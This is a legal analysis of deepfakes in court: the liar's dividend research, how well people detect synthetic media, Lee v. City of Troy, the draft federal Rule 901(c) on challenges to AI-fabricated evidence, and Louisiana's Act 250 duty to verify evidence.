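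A false claim that a recording is fake can help the person who makes it even if the court rejects it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the audio. The claim can delay the trial, force the other side to pay for experts and give the commander's supporters something to repeat in public.

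Cheng (2026), writing in the Virginia Law Review, is more optimistic, arguing that the existing authentication rules are more than sufficient, particularly as the public learns about deepfakes. Cheng points out that courts had similar worries about photographs a century ago. The argument holds if awareness lowers people's trust in recordings about as much as the real number of fakes warrants. If trust falls much further, it becomes easier for liars to dismiss real recordings as fake.

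### Politicians who called true stories fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) reported the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from calling true reports about them fake. They surveyed 15,287 American adults online between February 2021 and November 2022. Most participants read about a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In two of the five experiments, some watched a clip of the remark instead.

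The researchers then showed randomly chosen participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

Politicians gained support when they claimed that written stories about them were fake. Averaged across four experiments, the reply about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the reply blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, so these shifts are modest, but a single short statement produced them. In the first experiment, 44 percent of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent. That fell to between 32 and 34 percent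 when the politician claimed the story was fake.

The claims mostly failed against video. The reply about uncertainty had no effect in either experiment. The reply blaming opponents had no significant effect in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in 2022. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, and the survey took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. The researchers could not tell which of these mattered, or whether the two groups of participants differed. The comparison between text and video is imperfect, because a politician answering a written story only had to deny it, while one answering a video had to allege that it was a deepfake.

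It is less clear that the denials changed what people believed. Most of the experiments found no significant drop in belief, so some people may back a politician whose denial they don't believe. But in the last experiment, which covered only written stories, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent to 36 or 35 percent, depending on the politician's reply.

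Another experiment compared calling a recording fake with older tactics. Calling it fake won more support than apologizing, but only slightly more than a plain denial, and that difference could be due to chance. Part of the liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation, which defendants had long before deepfakes.

All five experiments predate today's video generators, and nobody seems to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026. The finding that the tactic works poorly against video comes from 2021 and 2022 and may no longer hold. *The Deepfake Effect* (Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt, 2025) reports preliminary results from a survey of 400 US voters, who often mistook genuine political recordings for deepfakes.

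### Telling real recordings from synthetic ones

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested how well people who might decide court cases can tell authentic media from AI-generated media. According to their abstract on Legal Theory Blog, 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into the two categories. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance.

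| Type of item | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Video, text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |

If the study used equal numbers of real and synthetic videos, accuracy below chance means that participants called real videos fake more often than they called synthetic ones fake. Suppose, with invented figures, that participants call 45 percent of synthetic videos and 55 percent of real ones fake. The likelihood ratio for a "fake" answer is then 45 divided by 55, or about 0.8, so a juror's feeling that a video looks fake would be weak evidence that it is real.

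Participants with legal training did no better than those without it. Participants were most confident about the kind of item they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. The abstract doesn't mention any test of warnings or of training in spotting fakes.

With only 28 items, a few odd-looking genuine clips could have lowered the video result. The participants also knew that some items were synthetic, because their task was to find them. They are therefore a better model for jurors who have just heard a lawyer call an exhibit a deepfake than for jurors watching an exhibit nobody has questioned.

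Poor picture quality may make a lawyer's claim that a recording is fake easier to believe. In one of three experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), researchers distorted the picture of a genuine recording without changing its content. Viewers found the message much less credible, though they learned as much from it as other viewers did. The researchers used only one video for each condition, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other recordings. But courts see a great deal of footage from cheap cameras and compressed phone messages, and jurors may distrust it before anyone claims it is fake.

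### From survey answers to verdicts

Schiff and colleagues measured the reactions of people who sat alone at a screen, saw a story for about a minute and had nothing to decide. Jurors hear witnesses cross-examined, listen to the other side's reply, take instructions from a judge and argue with each other. They are also supposed to decide what happened, whereas a voter can keep supporting a politician who probably made the remark.

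The second experiment included a situation closer to a trial, in which some participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. The claim had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and the fact-check removed nearly all of that gain. A prompt rebuttal in court might do the same, but this is weak evidence because the original effect was so small.

Trials can also make a small effect matter more. In a criminal case, a defendant who falsely calls a recording fake needs jurors only to have a reasonable doubt that it is real, not to believe that it is fake. American criminal juries must be unanimous. If an accusation made one person in ten seriously doubt a genuine video, and jurors reacted independently, about 72 percent of twelve-person juries would include at least one doubter. The other jurors might persuade the doubters, the doubt might spread, or the jury might fail to reach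 a verdict. A survey of individuals cannot show which is most likely.

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that tests mock jurors' reactions directly by showing them a genuine recording, having a lawyer call it a deepfake in front of only some of them, and then adding a rebuttal, a judge's instruction and deliberation. Lawyers sometimes cite older research on how jurors respond to pictures. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, cites a 2009 study in which jurors retained up to 85 percent of what they learned visually and about 10 percent of what they heard. The size of that gap probably depends heavily on the material, and jurors can remember a video without believing it.

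### Stopping the argument that anything could be fake

Judges can already limit general attacks on recordings. Rule 403 lets a federal judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, or a similar harm, substantially outweighs its value as proof. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easily someone can fake a text message. The Fourth Circuit appeals court held that the trial judge acted properly in excluding it. Furman quotes the court's objection that the defence offered the demonstration "without any effort to identify a connection to Peterson's case".

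Rule 403 covers evidence, but a lawyer can also raise doubts about a real recording in an opening statement or closing argument. Judges control those statements through their general power over the trial, and *Lee v. City of Troy* shows what can happen when a judge intervenes too late.

Lamont Lee sued police officers in Troy, New York, for using excessive force when they arrested him in March 2018. A barbershop's security camera had filmed the arrest, and the two sides brought different copies to the trial in May 2021. Lee's copy showed an officer dropping his knee on Lee three times. The officers' copy, in two clips with less than a second missing between them, showed him doing so only twice. The defence lawyer told the jury that Lee's copy was "manufactured" and the officers' copy was "official", but he had no expert or other evidence of tampering. Judge David Hurd (2021), in *Lee et al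 v. The City of Troy et al*, counted nine such statements over three days. The jury found for the officers.

Hurd threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Lawyers may not make comments "so unsupported by the record as to affect the integrity of the trial". Hurd had given the usual instruction that lawyers' arguments are not evidence, but decided it could not undo nine accusations. The instruction also did not cover an officer's testimony suggesting that someone had altered the video. Lee's lawyer had answered the accusation well in his closing speech, but by then the jury had been hearing it for three days.

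Besides the accusation, Hurd weighed the defence lawyer's appeal to regional prejudice. The lawyer had told local jurors that Lee had come up from New York City with his attorneys to "hit a home run". Hurd contrasted the case with *Tesser v. Board of Education* (2004), in which a lawyer suggested once, in closing, that the plaintiff had deleted the end of a tape. The judge in that case gave the plaintiff the remedy she asked for, and the verdict stood.

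Hurd accepted that Lee's side might have edited the video. He objected to the defence saying so without evidence, when it could have asked him to postpone the trial or allow a late expert. He also blamed himself for handling the dispute badly after learning of it about half an hour before the trial.

At a hearing in July 2022 in *Lee et al v. The City of Troy et al*, Chief Judge Glenn Suddaby heard five witnesses on where the copies came from. The barbershop's co-owner had saved the footage to her phone. A call interrupted the recording, so she rewound about 15 seconds and started again, and Lee's lawyers later joined the two overlapping clips. The officers now agreed that Lee's copy, including the third strike, was "fair and accurate", although the first jury had spent three days hearing that it was a fabrication. The accusation may not have decided the verdict, because jurors could also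 have found three strikes reasonable.

Lee's lawyers wanted to question the officers at length about the missing strike but conceded that they were not alleging fabrication. Suddaby allowed brief questions about why the officers had relied on their copy and, under Rule 403, barred anything further unless trial testimony made it necessary.

*Lee* concerned ordinary editing, not AI, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling did not punish the lawyer for his argument. In a separate order the same day, Hurd sanctioned him for telling Lee's side, after the verdict, to "choke on their manufactured evidence".

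Other judges have been more permissive. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a trial over the attack on the US Capitol in which the defence asked an FBI agent whether a video might be AI-manipulated. The prosecution objected, and the defence lawyer could offer no support for the theory, but the judge allowed the questions.

Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* reports that attempts to use the liar's dividend in court have failed. Most published rulings fit that account, but they don't record jurors' private doubts. In *Lee*, the side that claimed evidence was "manufactured" won the first verdict, which stood for four months.

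### When the accusation is true

A lack of evidence decided both *Peterson* and *Lee*, and an honest defendant may have none either. The man in the earlier example was home alone on the night shown in a convincing fake video. If his lawyer wants to show jurors how quickly software can make such a video, a judge following *Peterson* will ask what connects the demonstration to the video in his case, and the lawyer may have no answer.

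A demonstration that video can be faked is equally likely to be accurate whether the video in the case is real or fake, so it is not evidence about that video. It would still help a juror who assumes that nobody can fake a video, because that juror starts with the probability of a fake near zero and may ignore good evidence of forgery. But it would further mislead a juror who already distrusts most recordings.

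The results of Wang, Cerrone and Sevier suggest that whether a court should allow a demonstration of how media can be faked may depend on the medium. Their participants accepted synthetic audio too readily, so a demonstration of voice cloning might improve jurors' judgement. They also rejected genuine text and video too readily, which supports keeping out demonstrations like the one in *Peterson*. However, judging whether AI wrote a passage is not the same as judging whether a screenshot of a message is genuine.

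Judges sometimes rely on the general risk that recordings can be faked. New York's highest court did so in *Matter of M.S.*, although it also relied on the odd history of the clips. A judge who may consider that risk should be slow to stop a defendant from raising it with jurors.

Delfino, a law professor, proposes that judges decide whether a recording is a deepfake, instruct the jury on how to use it and limit lawyers' efforts to exploit the existence of deepfakes. This would have protected Lee, but it could badly hurt an innocent defendant if the judge wrongly decided that a video was real, because the defendant's lawyer might then be unable to tell the jury it was fake.

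A narrower limit would bar lawyers from alleging fabrication without evidence but let them point out what the other side has failed to prove. A defence lawyer could still tell jurors that the police never found the phone, that nobody traced the file and that no witness saw the event. Model Rule 3.1, the professional rule against frivolous arguments, permits this because it lets a criminal defence lawyer make the prosecution prove every element.

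A lawyer who goes further and calls the video a deepfake needs something specific. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* summarises federal judges' written survey comments on what they would expect from a challenger. Thirteen percent of the comments described a direct factual challenge, such as a glitch or a feature that does not match, and 8 percent described an indirect one, such as proof that the person had never been to the place shown. Only 3 percent called for sworn testimony, which is all the man who was home alone could offer.

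## The draft US federal rule on deepfake challenges

A federal judge who believes a video is fake must still let jurors see it if a reasonable juror could accept it as genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would let the judge keep some challenged recordings from the jury. The agenda for the committee's May 2026 meeting describes the rule as "prepared, but not approved", so it is not yet in force (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

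### Two steps

The draft rule appears in Furman's May 2026 report. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". In ordinary authentication, the proponent meets the same low threshold to support a finding that the item is authentic. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that AI fabricated the item. A lawyer who merely tells the judge that deepfakes exist would not meet the threshold.

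If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise, the jury doesn't see it. If the judge admits the item, the opponent may still tell the jury that it is fake. Furman compared this with a confession that a defendant says the police coerced. The judge rules first on whether to admit the confession, and the defendant can argue coercion again at trial.

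### A clip that is 45 percent likely to be genuine

Suppose the borrower in the loan case presents phone company records showing no call at the time of the alleged promise, and evidence that the lender's employee who supplied the recording had a paid account with a voice-cloning service. The lender relies on the friend who recognised the voice. The judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the recording is genuine, but accepts that a sensible juror who trusted the friend could put it at 60 percent.

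Today the judge should admit the recording, because the test is whether a juror could find it genuine. Under the draft, the borrower's evidence would be enough for the first step. The lender would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine, perhaps by producing the phone that made it or by showing that the call went through an app that leaves no trace in the phone company's records. If the lender had nothing more to offer, the judge would exclude the recording.

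If the judge's estimates are sound, 45 of every 100 recordings like this one are genuine, and the draft rule would keep them from the jury along with the 55 fakes. That is reasonable when jurors can't recognise the fakes, but it is hard on an honest lender with no other proof of the promise.

The draft applies only when "a party challenges" an item, so the ordinary low threshold would still apply to a fake that no party noticed. In *Mendones*, the judge's own review of the exhibits exposed the fake.

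### Why a witness's recognition would rarely be enough

A witness with knowledge is usually the easiest way to authenticate a recording. The committee explains in its draft note that such a witness would not ordinarily satisfy the second step, because a person who knows the speaker or the place may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the borrower's friend would recognise his voice in 95 of 100 genuine recordings and in 80 of 100 good clones. Recognition is then about 1.19 times as likely with a genuine recording as with a clone (95 divided by 80), so it is weak evidence that the recording is genuine. A judge who initially thought the recording 41 percent likely to be genuine would move to about 45 percent.

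The committee's reasoning is less convincing for a witness who took part in the event. If the lender's employee testifies that she was on the call and heard the promise, she is giving direct evidence that the conversation happened. She could be lying, but a clone can't easily fool her about whether she had the conversation. The word "ordinarily" allows a judge to rely on her testimony.

Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the result in two of the cases described earlier. In *Burnley*, the Virginia settlement case, recognising the voice would no longer have been enough. In New York's *Matter of M.S.*, the challenger would presumably have had to produce evidence of fabrication first. The majority might have found that evidence in the odd history of the clips, so it is less certain that the result there would have changed.

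### Notice, generative AI and self-authenticating items

The opponent must warn the other parties before trial that it intends to present evidence of fabrication, unless the judge orders otherwise. A judge could excuse a party who discovers the problem only after the trial has started. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants, who don't want to reveal their strategy, and that prosecutors might have to find an expert in the middle of a trial. Capra replied that a bare allegation would not force prosecutors to do this, but a defendant who has actual evidence of fabrication and reveals it late still could.

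The draft covers only generative AI, which it defines as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. The definition comes from a 2023 executive order. One committee member said he could not tell what it was meant to cover. Capra defended the limit to generative AI, saying other kinds of fake are much easier to detect.

That limit could cause trouble. A man who knows he never made a phone call knows the recording is false, but he may not know whether someone used a voice cloner or spliced old recordings. If the judge insists on evidence that generative AI was responsible, he could fail the first step even with a good alibi. Furman suggested covering every kind of fake, which would also remove the need for a definition. Capra had reservations because this would change settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts.

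The draft also covers self-authenticating items under Rule 902, such as newspapers, which currently need no witness to vouch for them. If an opponent produced evidence that AI had fabricated a newspaper page, the proponent would have to prove to the judge that the page was authentic.

### The proposed changes to Rule 104

The committee voted unanimously in May 2026 to seek public comment on two changes to Rule 104, which divides decisions between judge and jury. The first would add the standard from *Bourjaily* to Rule 104(a), so that a proponent must prove preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901(a) provides otherwise, so ordinary authentication would keep its lower threshold.

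The second would remove conditional relevance from Rule 104(b). At present, a party that offers a threat to show why a man was afraid needs enough proof that he heard it. Under the new text, the judge would decide whether a jury could reasonably find that the threat makes any disputed fact more or less likely. The committee found that some courts had used the lenient test in Rule 104(b) for questions that require proof by a preponderance of the evidence.

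The committee calls the phrase "proof sufficient to support a finding" confusing and wants to delete it from Rule 104(b). The deepfake draft uses almost the same phrase to set its first step. If both proposals went ahead, the committee would need to explain what the phrase means in the deepfake rule.

### From the first proposals to the present draft

The committee has been studying AI evidence since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and the lawyer Maura Grossman proposed an early version of Rule 901(c) to the committee. The challenger would have had to prove to the judge that an electronic item was more likely than not fake or altered. The judge would then have admitted the item only if the party offering it showed that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect.

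Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quotes Grossman as saying that judges need tools to keep suspected deepfakes away from jurors. The proposal would have given judges such a tool, but only after the challenger had persuaded them, so the challenger would have paid for most of the forensic work. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that Capra did not like the proposal. The balancing test is odd, because a recording that is probably fake has little probative value to weigh.

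Delfino proposed giving the whole question of authenticity to the judge, citing early studies that cast doubt on jurors' abilities. The later experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier weakens that argument, because participants with legal training did no better than the rest. But judges can also consider evidence that jurors may not hear, order a party to produce a device and give reasons that an appeals court can review.

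Having the judge decide leaves open who pays for the hearing. Under the committee's draft, each side pays for its own proof, and a challenger who passes the first step shifts much of the expense to the proponent. Delfino (2025) tried to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants when she revised her own proposal.

In November 2024 the committee chose to prepare a rule and keep it in reserve. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that Shapiro described it as something to have "in the bullpen". The draft text reproduced in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) kept the opening of the Grimm and Grossman proposal but dropped the balancing test and lowered the challenger's burden to showing that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the evidence.

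That version defined AI broadly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) included in its draft note any software that does work "previously thought to require human intelligence". Phone cameras use such software to sharpen and brighten pictures, so almost any phone photograph could have met the definition. By 2025 members preferred to limit the rule to generative AI, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, but they again decided against publishing it.

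### What federal judges reported

At the committee's November 2025 meeting, several judges wanted to know how often courts were seeing deepfakes, and Furman suggested a survey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. The Federal Judicial Center sent one to federal trial judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses, a rate of 45 percent. Fifteen judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Esquire Deposition Solutions reports that two-thirds of those fifteen had seen only one such challenge during 2024 and 2025, and that most of the challenges came in civil cases.

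The researchers traced four of the cases in court records. In one, the judge rejected an expert report as late, and never decided whether AI had made the material. Another turned out to involve a zoomed-in clip of evidence the court had already admitted. A third was the Texas informant case. The survey therefore counted accusations, which can be mistaken, and missed fakes that nobody noticed.

The survey also did not cover state courts, which hear most family cases. A Virginia state judge has called those cases a hotbed for fabricated images, according to Brinsa. The question did not cover text messages or documents, although the draft rule does. More than half of the judges surveyed did not reply.

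Among judges who had never seen a deepfake challenge, 55 percent wanted to amend the rules, compared with five of the fifteen who had seen one. Judges who have faced the problem may find it more manageable, but fifteen is a very small group. Even if both groups held the same views, five or fewer of the fifteen would favor an amendment about 8 percent of the time by chance.

Without a new rule, 82 percent of the surveyed judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge would require some initial showing. Judges also described that showing in their own words. In 42 percent of the answers they wanted a small amount of evidence, such as an affidavit, in 35 percent only a reasonable argument, and in 3 percent an expert. The draft requires evidence, so its first step is stricter than many of these judges would be.

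### The Boston meeting and the list of supporting facts

In May 2026 the committee could not agree on whether to publish the draft, so it arranged a panel of experts for its next meeting, in Boston on 15 October. The meeting was to consider whether the draft was necessary and workable, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a page of proposed questions for the panel from LCJ, a lawyers' group.

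Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check an item. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Brinsa, who read the panel's biographies, notes that both have worked on systems for labelling AI media. Their statements favour the approach their companies are building, but they also know the technology well. The panel also included independent specialists, such as James Horan of the US standards agency NIST and Hany Farid.

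If the forecasts are right, an opponent will seldom be able to meet the first step by pointing at the picture. Shapiro had raised this in May, when she asked how anyone could produce evidence that an undetectable fake was a fake. Capra answered that other signs could be enough, such as the device an item came from. In a memo of 15 September he proposed adding eight supporting facts to the committee's note:

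- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- audio or synchronisation glitches
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear. The rest can be checked without judging whether a face looks real.

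Several of these facts are also common in genuine recordings. For example, the Iowa video used to convict Max Amyda came without the original device. If judges treated any one fact on the list as enough, they would send many honest proponents to the second step. The last two facts are more useful because they are much more likely to be present when the evidence is fake than when it is genuine.

### Whether a sworn denial would be enough

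The man who was home alone has none of the eight facts unless his own testimony counts as independent evidence. At the May meeting, Furman thought a defendant might pass the first step fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient, and that a bare claim of a deepfake would not be enough.

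Furman's reading fits the draft's wording better. Under the low threshold, a judge doesn't weigh credibility, and a juror who believed the man would have to conclude that the video was false. But a guilty man can swear the same thing, at the risk of a perjury charge. If a denial were always enough, the first step would filter out only defendants unwilling to lie under oath.

In a case like Amyda's, the prosecution would then have to persuade the judge, and the victim's recognition of her room might not be enough on its own. The other signs that the Iowa video was real would probably be enough to admit it, but a similar video made today would be harder to defend. The committee could settle this by stating in its note when a sworn denial is sufficient.

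### Parties who cannot afford an expert

An opponent who can't afford an expert can still meet the first step if the right facts are available. For example, a tenant accused of threatening her landlord by voicemail could show that she was in hospital without her phone when the message was left. Using metadata is harder, because she needs the original file, which the landlord has, and someone who can read it. In a civil case she can demand the file during discovery, if she knows to ask for it.

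The second step could hurt a poor proponent more. Suppose the tenant has a genuine recording of the landlord threatening her, made on a phone she has since lost. The landlord hires an expert, who reports that the compression is unusual and the original file is missing. If the judge finds this sufficient, the tenant must prove that the recording is authentic. The judge may believe her because she heard the threat herself, but she also has an obvious interest in the result. A landlord with money could use the rule to keep out real evidence, which is the harm the first step is supposed to prevent.

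The draft rule has no provision for costs. A judge could reduce them by making the challenger explain why the supposed signs of fabrication would not appear in an ordinary forwarded file. Judges can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, but in most civil cases the parties have to pay the expert.

### A defendant's own video

The draft applies equally to the prosecution and the defence, which could be dangerous for a defendant. Suppose a man accused of a stabbing offers a bystander's video that shows him in another city at the time. A government examiner testifies that AI probably made it, and the judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that it is genuine. Under current rules, the jury would see the video. If jurors shared the judge's estimate, they could not put the probability of guilt above 55 percent and would have to acquit. Under the draft, the judge would exclude the video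 and the jury might convict.

In *United States v. Evans*, the birth certificate case, the appeals court left the jury to weigh the testimony against the defendant's document. Under the draft rule, the judge would have to do that weighing if the government had evidence that generative AI had made such a document.

A defendant might also argue that the exclusion violated the constitutional right to present a defence. In *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006), the Supreme Court struck down a state rule that barred evidence of another person's guilt when the prosecution's forensic evidence was strong. Supporters of the draft could answer that judges already exclude defence evidence under rules such as the one against hearsay, and that under the draft a judge would assess the disputed item rather than the strength of the prosecution's case.

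The committee has mostly considered the danger that a party will offer a deepfake as real evidence. One member imagined a defendant surprising prosecutors at trial with a deepfake of a cooperating witness doing something damning. She thought the draft was premature and would impose unequal duties on the two sides. Capra replied that existing law would let jurors see the video, whereas the draft would give the government notice and a higher standard to rely on.

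Exempting items that a criminal defendant offers would address the first concern but not the member's problem. It would probably still be the better choice, because a prosecutor faced with a fake can have an examiner testify to the jury, while an innocent defendant who loses a genuine alibi video may have no other evidence.

Shapiro also worried that defendants prosecuted over AI-generated images of child abuse might use the rule to exclude the images as inauthentic. Capra answered that the rule would not apply if the government admits the images are fabricated.

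### Whether to wait

Opponents of a rule argue that courts have always dealt with forgeries and can call experts when a signature is in dispute. Furman replied that deepfakes are much easier to make than older forgeries, harder to detect, and likely to have a strong effect on jurors. Opponents also argue that the threat of prosecution discourages people from offering fabricated evidence, but this argument is weak, since that threat did not stop the Texas informant.

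Shapiro also feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. That would depend largely on the first step, and she would probably be right if judges accepted any sworn denial there. She also urged the committee to wait because the contest between generators and detectors might look very different in two years. That is a better reason to keep specific detection methods out of the rule, as the draft does, than to leave the burden of proof unchanged.

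Capra argued that trial judges would gain experience with deepfakes, while jurors see only one case. The survey gives little support for this so far, because most of the fifteen judges had seen only one challenge. Judges may also never learn whether their rulings were correct.

The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment and saw no harm in it. Another member objected that the committee normally publishes a rule when it is ready to propose it, not to gather information. Furman warned in May that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect until December 2028.

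Published accounts of the Boston meeting do not report a vote on the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, which also includes a draft Rule 707 on AI results offered without an expert. If the committee published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2027 and kept to the timetable Furman described, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. States can act sooner, because the federal rules do not bind their courts.

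## Louisiana's duty to check evidence, and rules in other places

Louisiana has put a duty to check evidence on the lawyer who offers it, whereas the draft federal rule would test a disputed exhibit. Act 250 of 2025 mostly makes housekeeping changes to the state's Code of Civil Procedure, covering default judgments, mortgages and court notices, but its amendments to articles 371 and 1551 deal with fabricated evidence. The National Law Review calls these amendments the first statewide framework for AI-generated evidence. The governor signed the act on 11 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 August, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025).

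### What a lawyer must do before offering an exhibit

Article 371 already barred lawyers from knowingly producing false evidence. The current text, in Gulf Coast Legal Publishing's *Louisiana Code of Civil Procedure 2026, Updated Articles*, adds that this includes evidence "artificially generated or altered by any means". A new paragraph requires a lawyer to use "reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence" before offering it. A lawyer violates the article by offering evidence that the lawyer knew, or should have known through reasonable diligence, was false or artificially manipulated, without disclosing that fact. The court may punish the lawyer for contempt, and the lawyer may also face professional discipline.

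The words "should have known" mean that an honest belief no longer protects a careless lawyer. In the loan case, suppose the lender's lawyer already had phone company records showing no call, and knew that the employee who supplied the recording paid for a voice-cloning service. Offering the recording without asking any questions would probably break the article. A lawyer who examined the phone, questioned the employee and was still fooled by a good clone probably would not have broken it.

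The article doesn't define reasonable diligence, and its official comment explains only what counts as fabrication. The comment appears in *Civil Code and Code of Civil Procedure Comment Updates*, from the Louisiana State Law Institute, the state law-reform body that recommended the act. The comment refers to AI used to alter an original so that it is no longer accurate, or to generate evidence that supposedly existed before the lawsuit. It excludes highlighting and enlargement for emphasis, and demonstrative exhibits, such as a diagram that helps a witness explain an accident.

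The comment is narrower than the article. It leaves out a recording spliced with ordinary editing software, which has been altered "by any means" but not with AI. It also leaves out a fake voicemail supposedly left during the lawsuit, which is false evidence, because the comment covers only evidence that supposedly existed before the lawsuit began. A judge should follow the article in both cases, because the legislature enacted the article but not the comment.

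### What might count as a reasonable check

No published decision appears to have applied the new duty. In the closest case, from October 2025, Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court, ruled on a related article. Judge Timothy Marcel (2025), in *In re: Sanctions Order of Kenney*, described a lawyer who had cited three court decisions invented by AI. When the other side could not find two of them, her office sent AI-generated summaries of the same invented cases. Her corrected filing contained a new false quotation.

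The court upheld an order that she pay $1,368 for the 7.6 hours her opponents had spent on the problem. It also ordered three hours of training and reported her to the state's lawyer-discipline office. It relied on article 863, under which anyone who signs a pleading certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The filings predated Act 250 and involved legal citations, so the new duty was not at issue.

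Marcel's reasoning could still help a judge applying article 371. He held that good faith does not satisfy the duty of inquiry and that a lawyer cannot delegate it. He found it unreasonable to check AI output with more AI output, and thought that one false citation should lead a lawyer to check all the others. By the same reasoning, asking a chatbot whether a client's video is real would not be a reasonable check, and a lawyer who found one fake screenshot from a client would have to examine the rest.

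The comparison has limits because a lawyer can look up a court decision in a legal database and get a definite answer, but no such database exists for phone videos. A reasonable check of a recording would have to involve steps such as getting the original file, asking who made it and comparing the client's story with other records. An inconclusive result after those steps should not count as a violation.

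### Raising a challenge before trial

Article 1551 requires a party with "reasonable suspicion" that an opposing party has falsified exhibits to say so at the pretrial conference or at a pretrial hearing on admissibility. A party who knows or has reason to know that its own exhibits are false must disclose this.

Louisiana's rule would have helped in a case like *Lee v. City of Troy*, where the judge learned of the dispute over the barbershop video just before trial. The officers' lawyer would have had to raise any suspicion of tampering earlier, giving Lee's side time to bring in the co-owner who saved the footage.

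But the article does not say how the judge should handle the suspicion. Louisiana's Code of Evidence uses the same low test as the federal rules, and Act 250 did not change it. If the borrower in the loan case truthfully denies making the call, he has good reason to suspect the recording and must raise it before trial. The judge would still apply the low test, whereas draft Rule 901(c) could shift the burden to the lender.

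The timing is also flexible, because the court decides whether to hold a pretrial conference and Article 1551 sets no specific penalty for a late challenge. The judge's pretrial order controls the rest of the case, but the judge may change it "to prevent manifest injustice". A party who discovers a fake during the trial could rely on that exception. The article covers only civil actions in district courts, so it would not apply to a prosecution like Max Amyda's.

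### How a duty on the lawyer differs from a test for the exhibit

Article 371 punishes a lawyer who breaks the duty to check evidence, but it does not require the judge to exclude any evidence. A lawyer who carelessly offers a genuine recording may have broken the duty, but the recording remains admissible. Meeting the duty also does not guarantee that the evidence is real, so a lawyer can comply and still put a fake before the jury.

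A duty to check evidence has the advantage of applying even when nobody has challenged the exhibit. A test like the one in draft Rule 901(c) depends on the opponent noticing the problem and finding evidence of it. The proponent's lawyer can ask the client for the phone and the original file before the opponent knows the recording exists.

The duty to check applies only to evidence a lawyer offers "to the court". If a client fabricates a recording and the lawyer hands it over during discovery, the other side may settle before anyone offers it in evidence. The ban on knowingly producing false evidence might cover a lawyer who knew the recording was fake, but probably not one who was careless.

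The duty can also hurt clients with genuine recordings. A tenant who has lost the phone on which she recorded her landlord's threats may struggle to find a lawyer willing to offer a copy as evidence. The article does not require proof of authenticity, so a lawyer who questions her carefully and finds nothing suspicious should be safe. But a cautious lawyer might want a forensic report that the tenant cannot afford.

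### People without lawyers

Article 371 applies only to lawyers. The plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who submitted the fake witness videos in California, had no lawyer, so a rule like Louisiana's would not have applied to them.

Article 1551 requires "a party" to disclose its own falsified exhibits, which seems to include someone without a lawyer. But the disclosure must be "in accordance with Article 371", whose penalties apply only to attorneys. Article 1551's own penalties for disobeying a pretrial order or failing to take part properly are also written for "a party's attorney", so a judge would have to find a penalty for an unrepresented party elsewhere.

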